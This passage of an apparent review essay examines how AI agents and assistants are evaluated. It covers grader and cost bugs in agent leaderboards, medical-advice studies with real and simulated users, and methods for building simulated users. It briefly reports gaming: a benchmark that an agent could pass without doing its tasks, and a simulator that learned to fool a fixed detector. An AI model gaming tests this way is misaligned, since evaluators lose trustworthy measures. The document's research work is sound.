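Liu found two more faults in HAL's records. The cost column counted some model calls twice, which doubled the cost in 70 of 134 runs and left it correct in 46. One airline run with Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 but had cost $74.99. In 68% of 2,334 airline records, the grader had also added its own reference actions to the list of the agent's actions. In 58 of those records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list showed a complete correct solution. Anyone who used such records to study or train agents would mistake some of the grader's reference actions for the agent's own.

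Liu reported the faults on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, HAL's maintainers replied that they had reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers can't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. By 3 November, HAL's maintainers had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived records, and τ-bench's maintainers had not replied to Liu's report about the code that mixes the grader's actions with the agent's.

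### Regrading old conversations

When a benchmark's grader changes, its maintainers can regrade saved conversations instead of running the agents again. This costs little and removes one source of random variation, since the conversations stay the same. But Liu found that regrading changed the agents' ranking on τ²-bench.

The clearest case was release 1.0.1, which corrected the grader for the banking tasks. Its developers said that old and new scores were not comparable and published both. The changes reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 entries, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

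Release 1.0.0 changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the corrections but included no warning that they affected comparisons. Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved conversations from four models, and 77 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, which reversed the order of gpt-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

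A bug caused the largest change. The regrading program identified τ²-bench's telecom runs without a user by a single agent name, but four saved files used a slightly different one. For those files, the program rebuilt the test without the phone's tools, so every attempt to use the phone failed. It printed warnings but kept running, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A file with the expected agent name kept its original score. An outside contributor proposed a fix, but by 3 November the maintainers had not merged it or replied to Liu's report.

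Release 2.0.0 puts old and new results on separate tabs with a warning, which prevents accidental comparisons on the official site. Other versions of the test can still differ. Inspect Evals warns that its banking scores are not directly comparable with the official ones, because it gives agents different ways to search the bank's documents.

### What can go wrong without a simulated user

A single-step test avoids several of these problems. It has no user model that a company can retire. It ends when the model responds, so an unusual closing message can't stop the grader from running. A tester can also apply a new answer key to old responses without rebuilding a database or a phone.

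The answer key and the grading code can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks, including several without a simulated user. Seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, without completing any of its tasks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its automatically generated test inputs missed errors.

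Tasks can also change after publication if they depend on outside software. Terminal-Bench (2026) found nine tasks in version 2.0 where this had happened, along with other faults. The accuracy of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 was 12.1% higher with the corrected tasks in version 2.1.

Wang notes that scores can also depend on how a tester formats the prompt and extracts the answer. If every question uses the same template, a format that one model handles badly can lower its score across the whole test, and repeated runs won't reveal the cause. The same problem occurs in tests that use conversations. τ-bench's prompt tells models to write their output in JSON, a data format. In Japanese, this led Kimi-K3 to send pieces of JSON to the customer instead of ordinary sentences. Its retail score was 49.1% in Japanese and 82.5% in English, and the instruction probably explains some of the difference.

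Large single-prompt tests can also look more precise than they are. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong, so the questions aren't independent. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. The same caution applies to BFCL, whose 800 scripted conversations are variants of 200 scenarios.

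Leaked answers are probably a bigger problem for single-prompt tests, because a model that has memorised the answer can repeat it. In a conversation, the model may still have to get the customer's details and agreement before acting. But leaks affect conversational tests too. In December 2025, HAL removed the results of a third τ-bench scaffold because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

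### What a reproducible report must state

Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of episodes that reached the grader, the version of the grader and the source of every recorded action. Bjarnason and colleagues ask for several runs per task, with the number chosen according to the size of the difference that the tester wants to detect. Combined with Miller's advice on standard errors, these recommendations could produce a report like this invented one for an airline benchmark:

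| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model version, scaffold version, prompt, temperature and limit of 100 messages |
| Simulated customer | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, temperature 0, standard prompt from the benchmark |
| Tasks and grader | All 50 airline tasks, with the release number of both the tasks and the grading code |
| Episodes | 200 started (four per task), 196 graded, 4 discarded because the user model returned nothing |
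| Score | 118 of 196 passed (60.2%), or 59.0% with discarded episodes counted as failures |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 5 points, calculated from the averages for the 50 tasks |
| Baseline | An agent that does nothing passes 18 of the 50 tasks (36%) |
| Cost | Total for the agent and the customer, with each model call counted once |
| Records | Results for every task and run, and transcripts that label each action as the agent's, the customer's or the grader's |

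A single-step test doesn't need a simulated customer, but its report needs to include the exact prompt template and the rule for extracting answers. For either format, Liu also recommends putting a list of known errors in the downloadable records, because people who already have a copy may never see a notice on the leaderboard's website.

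## Medical advice: exam questions, simulated patients and real users

A medical experiment at the University of Oxford gave the agent the whole task in a single prompt, which the two studies that hired people to play customers never did. It also tried exam questions and simulated patients as cheaper substitutes for people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 1,298 adults in the UK, who took part between August and October 2024. The paper appeared in Nature Medicine after a 2025 preprint.

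### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold. Each describes the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including details that don't matter. Participants imagined that they were the patient and answered two questions:

- **Which healthcare service do you need?** The five options ran from self-care to an ambulance. The right answer was the one the three doctors had unanimously agreed on.
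- **Which medical conditions are relevant to your choice?** Four other doctors had listed the conditions they would consider. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on their combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without knowing which one. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers, and each person worked through at most two scenarios. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions directly, 60 times per scenario.

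| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without one (control) | Over 40% | Not significantly different from people with a model |

The control group named a relevant condition more often than people with a model did. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives the control group's rate as "more than 40 percent". The paper reports that the control group's odds were 1.76 times as high as those of people with a model, which would put its rate at no more than about 48%.

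Accuracy fell much less for choosing the level of care than for naming conditions, partly because the models weren't very good at choosing it themselves. Llama 3's users did not do significantly worse than Llama 3 alone. Across the study, 43.0% of answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Choosing the right service arguably matters more to a patient than naming the condition, so the 60-point drop in naming conditions exaggerates how much worse people's decisions were.

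### Where the information went missing

One scenario describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood spreads around the brain. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, quotes from two participants' conversations with GPT-4o about this scenario.

The first participant mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light, but left out that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended self-care with painkillers and a dark room, when the patient needed emergency treatment. The second participant said the headache was sudden and the worst ever, and asked what to do. GPT-4o raised the possibility of meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and told the participant to go to the emergency room.

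Bean and colleagues use the pair to show that similar messages can get opposite advice. But the two messages contained different information, and GPT-4o could have asked the first participant how the headache began. In a conversation about gallstones, Command R+ suggested indigestion to someone who hadn't said where the pain was or how often it came.

The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 participants later mentioned more symptoms, either unprompted or because the model asked.

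The larger drop came after the models had replied. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of their answers when they had the whole scenario, and in 69% of their conversations with people. Fewer than 34.5% of people's final answers included one. The rate fell by about 26 points before or during the models' replies, and by at least 34 points between those replies and people's final answers.

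This doesn't necessarily mean that people ignored clear advice, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. People named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant trusted the model because it "seemed pretty confident", but another, in a conversation about pain from a kidney stone, redirected Llama 3 after it misinterpreted the symptoms and reached the right conclusion.

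### How well the substitutes predicted the results

The first substitute was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it. Across three models and ten scenarios, the model's exam score was higher than its users' score in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for the level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

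The exam scores also did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard. Some of this may be noise, because the researchers found only six exam questions about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage, compared with 40 each about pneumonia and anaemia. Exam questions also supply the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, so a model can do well without questioning a patient or explaining anything to them.

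For the second substitute, GPT-4o played the patient. The researchers gave it the scenario and told it to use everyday language, keep its messages short and behave as if it had no medical knowledge. It consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions as the participants. The researchers ran each combination of scenario and model ten times, for 300 conversations.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
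|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated patients reproduced more than half of the drop in performance from models alone to real users when the task was naming conditions, but none of the drop when the task was choosing the level of care.

The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patient chose the right level of care either in all ten runs or in none. Repeating the experiment would probably produce almost the same scores, but those scores would still be a poor guide to how real people do.

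Bean and colleagues used a regression to check whether scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for people. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between two scenarios in simulation corresponded to a 10-point difference with people. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, in the same order.

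The slopes for the level of care are better than they look. Since nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means that people did about 33 percentage points better on scenarios where the simulated patients always succeeded than on those where they always failed. A difference of that size would be useful to know about, but with ten scenarios the true difference could be anywhere from 8 to 58 points. For naming conditions, the simulated scores did not indicate which scenarios people would find hard.

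The experiment tested only one user model with one prompt, so a better simulated patient might predict real users' results more accurately. The researchers preregistered the human study but added the tests without people afterwards to help explain its results.

### ChatBench: multiple-choice questions as conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison with 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. People recruited online answered some questions alone and others with the help of GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. They couldn't copy and paste the question, so they had to put it in their own words. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

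The researchers also tested the models alone in two ways. In the letter-only version, the model had to reply with just A, B, C or D. In the free-answer version, it could write whatever it liked, and GPT-4o then extracted its choice. The results for GPT-4o were as follows:

| Subject | Person alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free answer | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% |
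| High school maths | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% |
| College maths | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% |

(The last column covers people who went straight to the model. A second group tried each question alone first and had similar results.)

Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o scored 85% when it answered alone in free text, people using it scored 75%, and people alone scored 55%. The format of the single prompt could affect the score more than adding a person did. In high school maths, letting GPT-4o write out an answer raised its score by 36 points, while having a person use it to answer the question lowered the score by 15 points.

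The gap between the two models was also smaller when people used them. When the models gave free-text answers alone, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points on average. Its lead fell to 9 points when people used the model from the start, and to 5 when they tried the question themselves first. People's vague questions led GPT-4o to get some answers wrong that it had gotten right alone, but people also caught some of Llama's mistakes. A company that compares a large model with a cheaper one by testing them alone could therefore overestimate how much the large one would help its users.

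In this study, more of the loss came before the model answered. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations in which the person answered wrongly, although GPT-4o alone had answered the same question correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the person the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had left out part of the problem. In the medical study, the model had named a relevant condition in at least half of the conversations where the person's final answer had none. This study's multiple-choice format may explain part of the difference, since it is easier to match a model's reply to a listed option than to choose among several diseases and write one down.

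Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the person restates the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the person submits that answer. Laban and Hayashi cite this 34% as the share of people who conveyed the whole question, but that share must be higher, because the 34% includes only conversations that also completed the other two steps.

ChatBench's participants gained a lot from having a model, whereas the medical participants who used one did worse than the control group at naming conditions. The comparison groups partly explain this, because a model can be much more useful than no help without being more useful than a search engine. ChatBench told people not to use outside tools, while the medical control group could search the web.

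Chang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could simulate the human users. They trained one version on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how closely each method's accuracy on a question correlated with the accuracy of people using the same model, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Method | With GPT-4o | With Llama-3.1-8b |
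|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free answer | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Testing with the untrained simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than testing the model alone. The simulated user rarely made the mistakes people make, so it scored 100% on far more questions than they did. Training it improved the predictions considerably, although with Llama they were only slightly better than those from testing the model alone. The test data came from the same subjects and participant pool as the training data, so the results don't show that the trained simulated user would work for other tasks, such as medical advice.

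### Imagined symptoms and better questions

Ethan Goh of Stanford University told the New York Times that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. Participants weren't in pain or afraid, so they had less reason to keep asking, but unlike real patients, they had every symptom written in front of them. The control group was also imagining the symptoms, so the use of made-up cases can't easily explain why people with a model did worse at naming conditions. Low motivation could have reduced everyone's scores, but in ChatBench's pilot studies, paying for correct answers raised accuracy by only about 3 points.

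The age of the models is a more serious limitation. OpenAI has withdrawn the version of GPT-4o used in the study and told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions could reduce the information lost at the start of the conversation, but they wouldn't necessarily help people choose among the conditions a model suggests.

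The best evidence on whether asking users questions helps comes from people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a Google agent based on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four had instructions to gather more information, two by working through a doctor's standard questions and two by choosing their own. Each version listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the top five included the one the participant later reported receiving from a healthcare provider.

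The four versions that asked for more information were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led version, and each of the four was more accurate than it. The two that asked standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and the two that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The versions differed in their instructions, so developers may be able to get much of this gain without waiting for a better model.

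But the study measured the agent's list, so it covers only the first half of the problem Bean and colleagues found. It didn't test whether people understood the list, picked the right condition or sought the right care. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the Oxford study largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users, although more than half of the drop came after the model had named a relevant condition. Only 1,228 of their own participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is also an old model now.

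Other recent studies with patients measure different outcomes. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two structured agents with an ordinary chatbot in a trial offered to 5,960 US adults. People who used the structured agents were more likely to feel prepared for their appointment and confident about what to ask, but the trial didn't test whether they could identify their condition. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital where doctors watched every conversation. The doctors didn't need to stop any conversation under the safety rules agreed beforehand, but they stepped in with corrections or additions in up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients would have done better or worse without the chatbot.

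Tests of newer models on triage, the choice of how urgently someone needs care, still often use written cases without patients. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* uses 60 such cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that five newer models chose the right urgency 70.1% of the time when the request was worded naturally, and 63.6% when the prompt required them to use a fixed format. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the Oxford study, which used different cases and a different scale, but newer models evidently still make many triage mistakes even without a patient in the conversation.

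There is no known rerun of the Oxford experiment with models from 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap between a model alone and a person using it has narrowed, even if agents that ask more questions now produce better lists of diagnoses. A rerun would need new scenarios, because Bean and colleagues have published theirs along with the experiment's data, and newer models may have seen them in training.

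## Building simulated users from real conversations

The usual way to simulate a user is to tell an assistant model to play one. Developers train these models to be helpful, clear and complete, and the models keep those habits when they play users. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIMESIS* that real users can be vague, impatient or uncooperative, while assistant models playing them are cooperative, explicit and too similar to one another. Zhou and colleagues found that this creates an "easy mode" for agents, and that listing human habits in the prompt didn't fix it.

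Other researchers use records of real conversations to describe a particular user, to train a model to write users' messages, or to replay a past session with a new agent.

### Describing a real user

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine assistant models. In 450 of them, the assistant tutored the person on a maths problem, and in the other 459 it helped write a document such as an email or a blog post. Afterwards, the person rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

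GPT-4o then read each conversation and wrote a profile of the person. The profile could cover what they knew, what they wanted from the document, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. GPT-4o also played the user, with or without the profile, and rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

| | Tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message, people | 15.5 | 32.6 |
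| Words per message, no profile | 89.5 | 123.9 |
| Words per message, best profile | 23.5 | 58.2 |
| Correlation with people's ratings, no profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with people's ratings, best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Cost per conversation, people | $5.33 | $6.50 |
| Cost per conversation, best profile | $0.09 | $0.10 |

The correlations compare average ratings across 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. In tutoring, the best profile described only how the person interacted, for example whether they asked for clarification. Describing only the person's writing style, such as their grammar and punctuation, helped little in either task. Longer profiles also led GPT-4o to follow fewer of the instructions about interaction.

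The document-writing result is weaker than it looks because people rated most of the assistants about equally, except for the two Phi-3 models, which make up six of the 27 groups. If people put those six groups last, a simulator that did the same and ordered the rest at random would have a correlation of about 0.52. The actual correlation was 0.55 without a profile, which is hardly better, and 0.70 with one, which is a real improvement.

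The profile also comes from the conversation it is meant to help reproduce. Someone who got poor help may seem critical by nature, and the simulated user will then criticise any assistant. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the faults an evaluation should catch. If the simulated user is run with the same assistant again, the fault could even raise the correlation with people's ratings.

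In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) have a model play a user from a description of that person. A judge compares the new conversation with the original, and the judge's comments are used to revise the description. On 700 conversations, one round of comments raised the average similarity score from 3.41 to 4.93 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10. The description keeps the person's task separate from their behaviour, so a tester can give the same simulated user a new task.

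*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also bases its profiles on real conversations, and its benchmark compares simulated conversations with 600 real ones. According to Phan and colleagues, the project found that user models exaggerate the behaviour described in handwritten instructions, and that the exaggeration varies between models.

### Training a model to write the user's side

UserLM-8B is trained to predict the user's next message in a conversation, rather than the assistant's as in normal chatbot training. Its training data comes from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. UserLM-8B sounds more like a person than an assistant model prompted to play the user does, but it often fails to convey the whole task.

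Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this with a second stage of training. They first trained a model in the same way as UserLM-8B, then let it hold whole conversations and rewarded it for each one:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the model copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the model conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the model's messages as human, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 if the model ends the conversation after conveying every requirement and subtracts 0.2 if it ends too early. A natural conversation that ends early with four of five requirements conveyed scores 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6, while an unnatural one that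 conveys all five and then ends scores 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2.

The researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps. When they kept it fixed, the model learned to produce a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that fooled that detector, but only 11.3% of its conversations passed the final test of naturalness, compared with 42.0% for a model trained without any reward for sounding natural.

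In the test of the finished model, UserLM-2.0, each simulator had four conversations on each of 2,000 tasks. A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the requirements, ended properly, passed the quality check and got past at least one of three detectors.

| Simulated user | Requirements conveyed | Passes as natural | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
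| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 after the first stage | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real conversations | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

Of the conversations produced by the best simulator released before UserLM-2.0, 14.1% were valid. UserLM-2.0 more than tripled that rate. Its conversations cost less than real people's, but they are still lower in quality. On tasks with seven requirements, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid, compared with 82% of the real ones.

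Whether the second stage preserved naturalness also depends on which detector is used. A detector trained specifically on the simulator it was judging put the average probability that a person wrote the messages at 25.3% after the first stage and 9.4% for the finished model. A general detector's average fell from 50.7% to 36.1%. Only Pangram, a detector built to spot AI text of all kinds, gave the finished model a better score, up from 50.7% to 59.2%. The overall pass rate rose because a conversation needs to pass only one of the three detectors. The second stage clearly made the model better at conveying the task, but it may have made the model's writing easier to recognise as AI-generated.

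All of these conversations were ordinary chats, so UserLM-2.0 has not learned how people check a file or react when a tool fails, both of which matter when the assistant is an agent.

Phan and colleagues built MIMESIS for use with agents. They trained two small models on 21.2 million examples of user messages, then on 2,155 conversations in which people had explained why they sent each message and how they reacted to the reply. In the last stage, the models practised a range of tasks, including 13 awkward behaviours in customer support, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned or adding requirements once the agent has made progress.

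The larger model, MIMESIS-9B, scored 94.0 out of 100 on a RealUserSim test that compares simulated conversations with real ones on persona, style, technical skill, flow of information and pacing. Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6. On τ-bench, MIMESIS-9B had a calibration error of 6.9 points, while GPT-5.5 had an error of 18.8 points when it played the user.

The τ-bench comparison may mix results from two agents. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading assistant models played the user. But Zhou and colleagues reported the same 63.6% for GPT-5.2 with people, and the human reference scores in the two papers match. If the human results come from GPT-5.2 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, some of the roughly 20-point gap reflects a better agent. A simulated user that is harder to serve than real people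 could then appear well calibrated, because the agent's improvement would offset the added difficulty.

### Replaying a recorded coding session

A recorded session shows what one person wanted, but a tester can't simply send the same messages to a new agent. If a developer wrote "don't commit that yet", the message makes no sense to an agent that has nothing to commit.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), published in November, presents a solution. Language models read the recording and list what the developer wanted, what prompted each request, and how the developer judged whether it was met. For example, a developer might ask for a test only after a feature works, and reject any fix that skips a failing test. During the replay, a model checks the new agent's work against this list after every turn, decides which requests apply, and writes the next message in the developer's style.

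Kim and colleagues used 89 recorded sessions to test two abilities separately. To test copying, they gave each simulator the real conversation up to a point and had a judge compare its next message with the one the developer sent. They repeated this for three messages in a row, and with reworded versions of the sessions.

Copying can't show whether a simulator responds properly to an agent that behaves differently, because no recording contains the developer's reply to that agent. The researchers therefore looked for actions that the developer had objected to. They told one agent to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. A good simulated user should object less to the second agent, which should then do better on this score:

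score = share of goals met × (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1)

Both message counts leave out the opening request. If the agent meets 80% of the goals and the real developer sent five messages, the score is 1.2 when the simulated user sends three messages and 0.6 when it sends seven.

| Simulated user | Similarity to the real replies (0–100) | Similarity in reworded sessions (0–100) | Win rate of the agent that avoids complaints |
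|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the developer's goals | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% |
| SWE-Interact | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% |

SWE-Together keeps the developer's actual messages and decides when to send them. This made it much better than the goal-prompted simulator at copying, but no better at adapting. When the agent did something new, SWE-Together often had no suitable message. In 96% of its replays, it let the agent carry on at least once where the real developer had stepped in. SWE-WhatIf was the only design for which the agent that avoided complaints won significantly more tasks than it lost (52 to 23).

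The 66.3% figure is hard to judge. Avoiding an old complaint doesn't guarantee better work, so even the real developer might not have favoured the second agent every time. The test also covers only complaints that appear in the recording. If a new agent fills the code with comments and the developer never mentioned comments, the simulated developer ignores them. In 52% of its replays, SWE-WhatIf made at least one request that the developer never made.

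Sixteen people who use coding agents reviewed replays of their own sessions. They said 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Some found their simulated selves too formal, a fault that prompted assistants also have.

### Users who are difficult on purpose

Recordings contain whatever mix of people happened to take part. A tester who wants to know how an agent handles an angry customer may prefer to create one. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, added four kinds of difficult behaviour to an ordinary simulated user:

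- **Requests for unavailable services:** The user asks for something the tools can't do, such as reserving a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option.
- **Tangents:** The user chats about unrelated matters and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience:** The user may become angry when the agent reports a failure or takes too long. Each such event makes anger more likely, and an angry user stays hostile.
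- **Incomplete messages:** The user writes "Book train, 2" or sends a message halfway through a word.

Another model tracks which facts the user has conveyed and makes sure the agent eventually gets all of them. The researchers discard and rerun any conversation in which a fact is missing, so the agent can't fail simply because the user withheld a necessary detail. They also run each task with an ordinary user and with each kind of difficult user. This avoids the problem with τ²-bench, which gave different personas different tasks.

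Shim and colleagues tested five agent models on 89 booking tasks and 157 tasks from τ-bench. They report that success dropped significantly with difficult users, and requests for unavailable services lowered every model's success rate. Those requests and incomplete messages led agents to misuse their tools, while users' tangents and impatience disrupted the conversation. They left out eight τ-bench tasks in which the right outcome is a transfer to a human, because agents transferred difficult users so readily that success on those tasks would have meant little.

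*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), released in October, is a larger test with 580 tasks in ten domains. The user model receives one of 22 emotions, such as frustration, anxiety or relief, along with a level of politeness, urgency and trust. Unlike the customer in τ-bench, this user can give up. If the agent asks too many unnecessary questions, the user may end the conversation dissatisfied, and the agent fails even if it could have finished the job.

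| User model | Best agent | Average success | Success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.9% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | 78.6% | 66.5% |

GLM-5.3 scored only 51.9% with Qwen3-235B as the user. Changing the user model raised the agent's score by 26.7 points and moved it ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The main results cover only emotional users, so they don't show how much emotion lowered success. Part of the difficulty may come from the tasks, whose reference solutions average 6.5 tool calls, compared with 3.0 in τ-bench.

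Both benchmarks are stress tests of whether an agent can cope with a particular kind of user. They don't estimate how often it will succeed in service, because that also depends on how common such users are. Suppose an agent succeeds with 80% of ordinary customers and 50% of impatient ones. Its overall success rate will be 78.5% if 5% of customers are impatient, but 68% if 40% are. The stress test provides the 50% figure, but the company has to get the share of impatient customers from its own records.

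A representative sample needs realistic users in the right proportions. Among the difficult behaviours in their 2,155 annotated conversations, Phan and colleagues found 285 cases of unstated standards but only 78 of users who wouldn't properly answer a clarifying question. They warn that these counts don't show how common the behaviours are among users in general. Kim and colleagues' recordings of real sessions have a similar limit. The developers all chose to publish their work, and many were early adopters working on open-source code, so a bank testing a customer support agent would need a different sample.

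### Three standards for a simulated user

A simulated user can write like people do, lead to the same success rates as people, or produce the same ranking of agents as people would. Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the others, as Phan and colleagues' results show for the first two.

| User model | Similarity of writing style (1–5) | Ease of detection (0–50) | Calibration error |
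|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.92 | 42.3 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.81 | 48.7 | 18.8 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 3.70 | 38.7 | 6.9 |
| Osim-8B | 3.31 | 48.7 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.25 | 49.3 | 46.9 |

Ease of detection is how far a judge's accuracy at picking out the real person is from 50%, the rate for guessing. Osim-8B, built to simulate people, and Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model, score almost the same on both measures of text, but Qwen3-8B's calibration error is more than three times as large. Claude Opus 5 beats Osim-8B on both measures of text but has a larger calibration error. The text scores come from SimulatorArena's tasks and the calibration errors from τ-bench, so the difference in tasks may explain some of the disagreement. The calibration errors are also uncertain because they may come from a mix of agents, but that can't easily explain such a large difference between two simulators tested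 with the same agent.

Even the best detection score is poor. MIMESIS-9B's distance of 38.7 means the judge was right about 89% of the time, although the model scored 94.0 on the RealUserSim test. That test measures agreement on broad features of behaviour, whereas a judge comparing two conversations can tell them apart by a single detail.

A simulator can also rank agents better without being more realistic. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things such as web apps and games. SimulatorArena's simulator came closest to the reference ranking of the agents. Another simulator, based on detailed profiles, best reproduced both the general patterns of user behaviour and each individual's goals, limits and manner. SimulatorArena's may be the better tool for a developer who only wants to choose between two agents, but its conversations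 are a weaker guide to what users will do.

Evidence about rankings often rests on very few agents. Kim and colleagues ranked five models with SWE-WhatIf and compared the result with Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' coding sessions. The two rankings agreed on nine of the ten pairs of models, while SWE-Together's published ranking agreed with Agent Arena on eight. The result is encouraging, but a difference of one pair is too small to show that SWE-WhatIf ranks agents better.

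Measures of simulator quality can miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by changing the user's goal, removing requirements or telling the user to approve broken work. They then checked whether any score fell on four earlier sets of measures, adapted to their sessions. SimulatorArena's measures and SWE-Together's each detected six of the ten faults, and a third set detected five. The measures behind the User-Sim Index detected none, and some combined scores rose when the user accepted broken work.

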